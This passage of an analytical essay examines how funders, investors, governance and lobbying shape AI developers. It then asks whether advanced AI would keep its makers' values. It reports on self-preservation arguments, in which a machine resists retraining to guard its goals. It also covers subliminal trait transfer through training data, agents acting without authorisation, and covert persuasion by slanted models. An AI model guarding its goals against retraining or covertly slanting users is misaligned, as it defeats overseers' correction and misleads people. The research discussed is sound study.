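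Yet a sponsor that picks the problem doesn't necessarily keep control of the solution. In 2003 DARPA began paying SRI International, a research institute in California, to lead development of a software assistant that would make military command more efficient. SRI spun off a company from that work, Apple bought it in 2010, and the assistant became Siri, a consumer product. DARPA also held races for driverless vehicles from 2004, when Congress wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to run without crews by 2015. The army missed that target by a wide margin, but several of the racers went on to build driverless cars for Google.

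Numerical control, which runs machine tools from instructions written in a programmer's office, turned out differently. The US Air Force paid MIT to develop it, then helped create a market by buying the machines for its contractors. Machinists lost bargaining power in civilian workshops too. So a technology may outlast its military purpose and still affect who holds power, particularly if the sponsor's early purchases have already driven out the alternative design.

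### Who can afford to do the work

The most expensive AI research now happens inside companies. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that industry carries out almost all of the training runs that use the most computing power, which academic laboratories can't afford alone. According to MIT's Sloan business school, companies produce 96% of the largest AI models in a given year, and their models are on average 29 times larger than academic ones. About 70% of people with a doctorate in AI now take jobs in industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* lists access to data as another advantage, since firms collect it in the course of business.

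Companies can influence what academics study without funding them or telling them what to think. Nur Ahmed, who led the research behind several of these figures, said that many researchers he spoke to had dropped lines of work because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete, according to Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*. They chose other problems because of what companies could afford. The same shortage keeps most academics from testing how pretraining affects a large model's politics.

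Direct corporate grants are less common than this dependence might suggest. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% named an industry funder and 51% named a public or non-profit one. The share naming an industry funder rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. On these figures, public and non-profit funders have much more influence than companies over which problems researchers study.

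The 79% in the study by Birhane and colleagues is higher because they counted any paper with a corporate author, while Gnewuch and Ruas counted papers that acknowledged industry funding, and company employees rarely thank their own employer for a grant. Birhane and colleagues also looked only at the most-cited papers, where companies are better represented. In the larger sample, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. So companies can fund a fairly small share of the field's research and still account for a large share of what other researchers read. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their counts as lower bounds. They also suspect that the fall after 2020 may mean companies now publish more through their own channels, which would make the conference figures less reliable each year.

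### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known attempt to show that this money does harm, compares technology companies with cigarette makers. It lists four things the tobacco industry got from funding universities: a responsible public image, a say in universities' events and decisions, influence over research questions, and a supply of friendly academics.

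The evidence against the tobacco companies is strong because litigation forced them to hand over their documents. Their research council, whose grants lawyers often controlled, rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous. It funded basic cancer research and studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw, as evidence of the industry's good character, a list of the universities and medical schools that had taken the council's grants.

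Leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and sent papers on certain subjects to its policy and public relations staff. Google also planned and paid for a conference meant to shift the debate about competition law, and invited a token critic. Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at the company, cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning the funding.

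Abdalla and Abdalla checked the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants and awards from 14 large technology companies. The last two columns of the table show how much the results depend on the professors whose funding could not be determined.

| Professors | Number | Known to have had direct funding | Share of those with known funding | Share of everyone |
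|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 49 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

There is little support here for the charge that companies seek out people who might criticise them. Among professors whose funding is known, those who had written about ethics were no more likely to have had direct company funding than AI professors in general. Counting past jobs, internships and scholarships as well, 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known histories had some tie to a large technology company. But such ties are so common at these four universities that there is almost no one without them to use as a comparison.

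Abdalla and Abdalla raise most of the obvious objections themselves. Many people think that technology companies have done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarettes. The harm from a recommendation system is also much harder to establish than a death from lung cancer. The four elite universities they studied may not represent the rest. A researcher who wants to examine a company's system often needs the company's permission, so refusing all contact would give up some of the most useful criticism. And no court has made the technology companies' internal files public, so the two researchers don't claim that the companies intend to distort anything.

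Colleagues who read early drafts objected that peer review would catch biased work. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that medicine had peer review too. Their reply has some force, because reviewers who catch mistakes in the papers they see still can't review the ones nobody got the money to write. Abdalla and Abdalla also admit that they chose tobacco as their comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because readers had been too relaxed about conflicts of interest. A reader should probably discount the comparison a little for that reason. Funding can still steer research when every researcher is honest. Google used much the same reasoning when it dismissed a critical campaign group's work because Oracle, a rival, had paid for it.

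### What investors have asked for

An investor with a stake in a developer has a reason to care how the developer behaves, but the stake alone doesn't show that the investor asked for anything. A few published terms show that some investors did.

In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, promised OpenAI up to $40 billion, but disclosed that it could halve the sum if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed a restructuring that October. It had already wanted to restructure, so the deadline may have affected the timing more than the decision.

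Cloud companies can also impose terms on how models are released. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025, they announced that OpenAI could now let anyone download models that met certain capability criteria, and could sell to American national security agencies through any company's cloud. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and rented computers to it, had evidently negotiated over who could obtain OpenAI's models and how. Such terms affect who depends on whom, but none of the announced terms concerned the opinions expressed in a model's output.

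Anthropic has faced the same problem with money from the Gulf. It ruled out Saudi investors in 2024 on national security grounds. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He didn't expect the investors to get formal control, but he worried that the hope of more money could give them influence anyway and make it harder to refuse requests such as building large data centres in the region. He planned to see how much the company could raise without agreeing to such requests. The message shows that Anthropic decided to accept this risk, but not that it made any concessions.

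Advertisers are a newer source of money for chatbots. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and promised that they would not influence its answers or appear near conversations about politics. The promise doesn't cover a slower effect, in which a company that earns money from users' attention trains its models to hold that attention. A model trained that way might agree with its users more often. Its political answers would then move left for left-leaning users and right for right-leaning ones, so the change wouldn't show up as an overall lean.

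### Donors and superintelligence

Critics of philanthropy complain instead that wealthy donors have turned research and policy towards superintelligence and away from harms that people already suffer. Many of these donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Several critics make this case to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast about a special issue of the journal First Monday.

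Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, said that charities linked to the movement spend $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in Congress, and asked how much attention that takes from other ideas. Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied the AI safety community, described grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried. Some of the grants bought computer science professors out of a term's teaching to do safety research. By her account, professors sometimes took the money as an ordinary grant, without asking about the project behind it.

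Donors do spend money to change what people work on, and they say so when they advertise the grants. The critics don't show that this displaces other work. To do that, they would have to find a congressional office that dropped a bill on, say, biased hiring software because a fellow had persuaded it to worry about superintelligence. Donors reply that they pay for work on a neglected danger, which companies have little commercial reason to study, and that an extra fellow in an office leaves everybody else free to carry on with their own work. I.J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines also doesn't become less sound when a rich man finds it frightening. But Metcalf has a point about time, because a legislature can hold only so many hearings a year.

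The acknowledgements of the study by Birhane and colleagues are evidence against the view that funders get what they pay for. Pratyusha Kalluri held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest donors to AI safety, and William Agnew held one from the Defense Department. They helped write one of the sharpest attacks on the concentration of power in AI, and then led the study of surveillance. A funder that wanted obedience would have chosen other people, though two people don't prove much, and a doctoral fellowship leaves more freedom than a contract with deliverables.

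### Does the money reach a model's answers?

The large comparisons of models' political answers group the models by developer, country or language, not by funder, so the evidence on funders comes from a few suggestive cases. Elon Musk owns and funds the company behind Grok, and Grok's answers shifted after he complained about them, but he also runs the company, so his funding isn't needed to explain the shift. Jais, an Arabic model that a government-founded university in Abu Dhabi helped to build, came out near the conservative end in the study by Buyl and colleagues. The state's money might explain that, but so might the Arabic text Jais was trained on or its makers' idea of what Arab customers want.

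Researchers could test fairly easily whether funders shape a developer's models. Suppose a Gulf state fund buys a stake in a developer. Researchers would put the same few hundred questions about Gulf governments to the developer's models from before and after the deal, and to models from the same periods by a rival that took no Gulf money. If the share of critical answers fell from 60% to 45% at the developer and from 60% to 52% at the rival, the eight-point drop common to both would reflect some general change in how companies train models. The developer's additional seven-point drop would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove that the fund had asked for anything, because a company can flatter an investor without being told to.

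### Funders who choose people who already agree

When a grantee shares the funder's opinions, the money may have changed the grantee's mind, or the funder may have picked someone who already agreed. A list of grants doesn't show which happened. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement they now criticise, told Hendrix that DeepMind's founders started the company because they believed superintelligence would be the turning point of human history. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 because it saw a chance of profit. If this account is right, Google's money amplified a belief that the founders held before the purchase.

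To separate a grant's influence from the funder's choice of recipients, one needs to compare people who had similar views beforehand but differ in whether they got the money. Foundations that score applications create such groups unintentionally. If the cut-off is 70 points, an applicant with 71 and one with 69 are probably much alike, and a researcher could follow what both groups publish over the next five years. Suppose that 40% of the papers in each group concerned superintelligence before the decision. If the share later reaches 60% among those just above the cut-off and 45% among those just below, the grant accounts for about 15 percentage points. If both groups end at 45%, the funder chose whom to support but did not change how much they wrote about superintelligence.

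The collapse of FTX in November 2022 allows a cruder version of the same comparison. Some applicants to its Future Fund had received their grants, while others had been promised money that never came, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The professors in Ahmed's account who took a grant without looking into its purpose would be especially informative, since nobody could say they had agreed all along. The scandal complicates the comparison because it gave both groups a reason to distance themselves from the movement.

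Funders can shape a field by choosing whom to support, even if their grants change nobody's mind. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 20 study superintelligence and 80 study discrimination, privacy and other present harms. A donor gives each of the 20 enough money to hire two like-minded colleagues. The field now has 140 researchers, and the share studying superintelligence has risen from 20% to 43%, though nobody has changed their views. A minister who asks ten of them at random for advice will now hear from about four who study superintelligence instead of two.

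## Would a far more capable AI keep its makers' values?

A developer that dislikes its model's politics can still retrain the model, but a machine far more intelligent than its makers might not stay as they left it. Some people expect such a machine to reason its way past its makers' politics. Others expect it to keep the values they gave it and guard them against change. It might also pick up values in training that nobody chose. The critics of the Singularity movement worried that the machine would carry its makers' politics, which is straightforwardly right only if it keeps the values they gave it.

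### Would intelligence bring better values?

In an essay published by GBH, an American public broadcaster, a sceptic about the Singularity hoped that machines smarter than people might also be more reasonable. The hope has some basis, because people have often dropped a prejudice after learning more about its targets. But predicting this outcome requires believing that there are moral facts, that enough intelligence will uncover them, and that whoever uncovers them will act on them.

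In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence does not bring good motives with it. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be superb at all of these and have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal.

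The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom doesn't depend on Hume. Even if moral facts motivate everybody who fully understands them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to fully understand them and still plan brilliantly. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, for instance by booking all his operations for Tuesdays.

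This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that intelligence guarantees good values. We can conclude much less from it about any particular machine, because the thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values. That was reasonable in 2012, but developers now train models on an enormous amount of human writing, including moral arguments. A machine trained this way might well respond to those arguments, but it would do so because of its training, not because of intelligence as such.

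Political opinions also mix values with beliefs about facts. A superintelligence would presumably correct the beliefs, so it could reject many of its makers' opinions and still serve their values. Suppose a developer trains a machine to raise the incomes of the poorest tenth of the population, and the machine starts out in favour of a high minimum wage. If it then finds that the policy puts those people out of work, it will drop the policy to serve the same goal, even though this may put it at odds with its makers' party. If they had trained it to defend the minimum wage for its own sake, the same finding would not have changed its position.

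The GBH essay also argues that giving machines "our values" is wrong, because a machine that can have values is a person, and imposing values on a person amounts to slavery. This objection is about what developers should do, not what the machine would become. The essay also overlooks that training always gives a model some values, so if developers didn't choose them, the training text would determine them.

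### Why a machine might guard its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He thought almost all such systems would protect their utility functions (the scores by which they rank outcomes) from modification.

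Bostrom makes the same argument under the name "goal-content integrity". A machine whose only goal is to maximise the area of protected forest might expect to protect 900,000 hectares over the next decade. If its owners retrained it to build houses, it would protect only 200,000. The machine judges both futures by its current goal, so it counts the retraining as a loss of 700,000 hectares. The houses would satisfy the retrained machine's new goal, but that doesn't affect the comparison. The machine therefore has a reason to prevent the retraining, although nobody gave it a fear of death or a dislike of change.

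Both writers allow for exceptions. In Bostrom's account, an agent might make keeping agreements one of its final goals, and let others verify this, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it. It might have a goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It might also discard part of its goals if storing that part took more resources than its likely importance justified.

Such a machine would protect whatever goal its training had actually produced. If the makers of the forest machine had wanted healthy woodland but had rewarded it for hectares on a register, it would protect the goal of registering hectares. Bostrom therefore argues that we can predict a superintelligence's goals from its designers' aims only if they succeed in building those aims into it.

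### A programmer's reply

Omohundro illustrated his argument with a chess-playing robot, which without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself. Greg Fish, a programmer, thought this was backwards and would have been much more afraid of the robot's programmer than of the robot. In *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011), a post on his blog World of Weird Things, he wrote that a robot has an off switch and no way around it unless a programmer supplies one. The chess program runs in one layer of software and reaches the hardware only through other layers. It couldn't find the settings that control shutdown unless someone gave it a way to do so.

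In roughly its strongest form, the critics' premise that humans write the code is that a machine does only what its programmers specify, so any politics it has must be theirs. A commenter called Brett answered that nobody would need to specify the dangerous part, because a machine told to find every possible victory in chess might work out for itself that it needed more electricity and factories. In his replies to readers, Fish kept asking for the technical design of such a machine, which was a fair demand in 2011.

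Training by examples and rewards has since weakened Fish's case. Developers write the program that trains a language model, but not the billions of numbers that the program adjusts. If a company rewards a model for satisfied customers, the model could learn to agree with each customer's politics, even though no line of code mentions politics or flattery. Fish did consider systems that learn, and thought that engineers could analyse them after every round of training. Developers do test their models repeatedly, but they find only what somebody thought to look for, and xAI missed Grok's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions.

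The separation between layers has also weakened, because companies now let models run commands on computers and browse the web. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents, models that use such tools to carry out tasks, had done things they were not authorised to do.

The developer is still responsible. People at the company chose customer satisfaction as the target, chose the conversations to train on, and released the model after looking at the test results. A drug company doesn't design side effects either, but it decides what to test for and when to start selling. Fish was right to focus on the people, but wrong to think that one could predict the machine's behaviour from their instructions.

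### Do today's models have values to keep?

The argument about guarding goals applies only to a system with fairly stable goals, and it is far from clear that language models have any. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such goals in 23 models. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, in both orders, and required it to answer "A" or "B" for the one it preferred.

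If a model's choices are consistent, one should be able to place all the outcomes on a single scale. The researchers gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1.0 and y of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A model that preferred parrots to cats, cats to dogs and dogs to parrots would fit no such scale. In the largest models, the chance of finding a circle like this among three outcomes was below 1%, and the scale predicted their choices better than it did those of small models.

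The researchers then did the same with 150 proposals for American policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. Most of the models had very similar preferences, which the researchers see as consistent with earlier reports of a leftward lean. They mapped the models alongside more than 30 politicians and party averages, but these comparison points are unreliable because another language model guessed the politicians' answers.

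Some of the preferences look unintended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and it is hard to imagine anyone at OpenAI asking for that. More capable models also had more similar preferences overall. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. Someone who believes in moral convergence could instead cite the similarity as evidence that more capable models are approaching the moral truth, but the low value GPT-4o put on American lives makes that hard to believe. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training equally capable models on very different text.

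Larger models also showed a hint of protecting their values. When the researchers described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, larger models tended to rank the more drastic reversals lower. But ranking a description is very different from resisting retraining, and Mazeika and colleagues say that their results do not show present models resisting changes to their values. In the same study, they trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias shrank, including in situations that the training had not covered.

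Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that this method, fitting a scale to a fixed set of choices, proves little. If a model prefers a new clinic to a new library, it should also prefer a better-equipped clinic to the same library. They took 100 of the original outcomes, had another model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if its preference for the outcome never fell as the versions got stronger. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54%. Letting the models reason first raised these figures to 59% and 74%. The test is strict, because one small dip counts as a failure, but the smaller model's better score does not fit the claim that more capable models have more coherent values.

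Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that seven models had consistent preferences on policy and other subjects, then tested whether these preferences affected the models' work. They told a model that if its essay won a competition, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. They did the same with grant abstracts, translations and accident reports on computer systems. Judges who didn't know which was which chose the work done for a preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, close to chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time.

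This matters less for political answers, because a model that consistently picks one policy over another will recommend it to users whether or not it would work harder for it. It matters a good deal for Omohundro's argument, which depends on an AI having goals that direct its behaviour from one task to the next. However, the models did worse work when the prize would fund something plainly harmful than when the prompt named no cause, so values that developers train in on purpose can affect a model's performance.

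### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model can pass on a trait without having goals of its own. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that this can happen in a way no reader of the training data would notice. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student started from the same base model as the teacher and never saw the instruction about owls. The student often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

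How often this happens depends greatly on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, using cats and about 25,800 number sequences. The student named the cat 3% of the time when training could adjust the whole network. The figure was 87% when training could adjust only a very small add-on to the network, a common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) that needs little computing power.

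*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of this method. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion, because training the whole network also passed the preference on when they used far more number sequences. However, for each set-up they report results at the training speed that passed the preference on most strongly, so their figures show that this can happen but not that it usually does.

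Cloud and colleagues argued that the effect needs a teacher and a student with the same starting model. This is plausibly because two copies of one network store things in the same places, so a change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also makes the rest of the student more like the teacher. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. But Liu and colleagues used puzzles and mathematics to pass political leanings from Llama teachers to three student models, two of which belonged to other families, Qwen and OLMo. Perhaps written answers carry more clues than bare numbers do.

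Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher model only reworded sentences unrelated to its favourite animal, and a search for telltale keywords found nothing. Besides checking its training data for political content, a company should therefore record which model wrote the data, and prefer a writer model that started from a different base from the model it is training.

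### When models help to build their successors

Feng and colleagues point out that models now write training examples for other models, filter their pretraining text, label preferences and judge answers. Models also do a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

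These figures measure research, not how much of the next model's training data a model writes. Running an experiment on faster chips gives politics little chance to spread. It is more likely to spread when a model writes the example answers or grades them, especially if the new version starts from the same base model as the old one. A guideline written for raters years ago could then keep shaping new models after its author had left and the company had deleted it.

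Whether the influence fades or grows depends on how much of it each version inherits. If every version picks up 90% of its predecessor's leaning, 59% is left after five versions. If every version exaggerates the leaning by 10%, it grows by 61% over the same span. Nobody has published the real factor for a commercial model. Liu and colleagues found exaggeration of majority views, which makes growth quite possible when one model's answers are used to train the next. Retraining can sometimes remove a leaning, but only if the company looks for it, and if the company uses the old model to check, that model may not detect the leaning.

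In this way, an AI could end up with values that nobody chose, even though people were in charge at every stage. This prediction also has the most evidence behind it today. The case for goal-guarding rests mainly on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, and the case for moral convergence rests mainly on a disputed view of ethics.

### Value lock-in

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values governs advanced AI and can no longer be changed. It requires values that stay the same and a system that nobody can replace. Robert Moses's bridges outlived him, but they were not locked in, because a highway department with enough money could always have rebuilt them.

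Of the three predictions, the prediction that a superintelligence would preserve its goals makes lock-in most likely, because the machine would then work against any correction. Bostrom's extreme case is a "singleton", a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and could set policy for the whole world. Several of the reasons he gives for an agent to change its own goals involve needing other parties' trust or having to satisfy their wishes. If several powerful systems had to bargain with one another, each might give up some of its makers' politics, but a singleton would have much less need to do so.

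Moral convergence might also produce a single fixed set of values, but it wouldn't be any particular maker's set, because rival machines would reach the same one. People would still have to rely on the machine's judgment that these values were right, much as they would with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

Values that no one chose work against lock-in as long as they keep changing. But a line of models could drift for several generations until one was capable enough to stop the drift and protect whatever values it happened to have. Those might be a distorted form of its makers' politics, or something that is in no party's platform, like GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality. An obedient AI would avoid this, but a small group that controlled it could use it to lock in their own values.

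A developer therefore has to find and correct unwanted values before a model can resist correction. The experiment with the simulated citizens' assembly shows that researchers could do this with a model from 2024, which did not resist.

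## Who decides how advanced AI is designed, and who else could?

Most of the people who can currently correct an AI system's values work for the company that built it. Executives can overrule the staff who train the model, and a board of directors can dismiss the executives. The four developers in the table differ most in who chooses the board.

| Developer | Who chooses the board | Who or what could limit them |
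|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| Anthropic | A trust whose members own no shares can choose most directors, and shareholders choose the rest | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who holds most of the votes in its parent company, SpaceX | Ordinary company law |
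| Google | Shareholders of its parent company, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes | Ordinary company law |

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, but the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, which weakened this oversight because they were largely supervising themselves.

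OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Both are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that purpose, so a teacher who thinks Claude gives her pupils slanted answers has no right to do so.

The formal rules don't always decide who controls an AI company. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Loyalty may not have been the employees' only motive, because they were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company surviving.

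Staff elsewhere have had mixed success in influencing their companies' decisions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and a year later it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. At xAI, no trust or foundation can overrule Musk, although the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 suggests that one employee with the right access can alter a model's answers for a while.

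Neither OpenAI's foundation nor Anthropic's trust is known to have changed how a model answers political questions. These bodies would matter more in a dispute about power, such as if a founder wanted to sell a system for a purpose the directors thought dangerous.

### Paying to influence the rules

Developers also try to influence the laws that would limit them. Time magazine reported in 2023 that while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI argued to officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed a safety law for the largest models. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for changes and got some of them. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it.

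By the 2026 midterm elections, people in the industry were spending far more, mostly through super PACs. These American political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. In its announcement, Leading the Future (2025) promised to support candidates who favoured a "consistent national regulatory framework", which would replace separate state laws. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation.

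An opposing group, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, to support candidates who wanted more government oversight.

Voters could easily miss the purpose of a pro-AI super PAC's spending. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that praised him as a Trump conservative and promoted "American technology investment" but did not mention AI directly.

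The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had backed AI regulation. It spent about $8 million against him, and he lost his congressional primary in June. The network did worse in the general election. Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost despite $4.8 million from two AI-linked committees, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Most of Leading the Future's other candidates in close races also lost. Brockman had already backed out of giving another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

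These losses don't show that the money was wasted. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's calculation that the two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races. Primaries have fewer voters, so a given sum can matter more. Politicians in both parties also saw what happened to Bores. A count of wins and losses won't include legislators who quietly drop a bill to avoid the same treatment, or those who were going to drop it anyway. Leading the Future's many safe winners are equally poor evidence of its influence, because most of them would have won without it.

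Anthropic's donations raise the same concern about power as Brockman's, even for people who like the rules Anthropic supports. A company that funds the campaigns of the people who would regulate it has an advantage over everyone else with an opinion about AI. Large developers can also afford to comply with strict rules more easily than small ones.

### How persuasive are the models?

Control over a model matters more if the model can change what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding test so far, compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The table shows the change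 in ratings, in points, relative to people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | How much more the AI models produced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
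| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

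In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about long-term opinion, but a campaign only needs its effect to last until polling day. However, few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot outside a paid experiment.

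Earlier studies found smaller effects on votes. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one in Nature in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Another, in Science, tested nearly 77,000 people in Britain on more than 700 topics, according to The Spokesman-Review. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, the Science researchers warned that powerful groups with special access to persuasive post-training methods could gain even more power, though they thought groups with few computing resources could use the methods too.

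Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a developer could influence a political contest even if both sides had equal access to its model. For example, both sides in a referendum on rent control might pay the same price for a model that its developer has trained to argue well for landlords and badly for tenants. The developer could do this openly, by having the model refuse to argue for one side, or covertly, by making that side's arguments slightly worse. Anthropic's test with mirrored requests could detect roughly this kind of bias.

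### Does a slant work without an order to persuade?

The experiments above measure what a model can do when it is told to persuade. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to the case of a user asking an ordinary question in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and did not mention bias until the end.

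The participants first used the model to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On two subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative model moved Democrats to the right. Their odds of a larger shift to the right were about four times as high as with the neutral model (logistic regression coefficient 1.44, e^1.44 ≈ 4.2). The result for Republicans was almost the same. The liberal model had no extra effect on these subjects, perhaps because the neutral one had already moved people to the left.

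Participants then acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. On average, Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Noticing the bias did not protect people from it, though those who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected.

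Such a slant need not be partisan. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots which framed American defence spending in terms of particular values changed people's budget choices.

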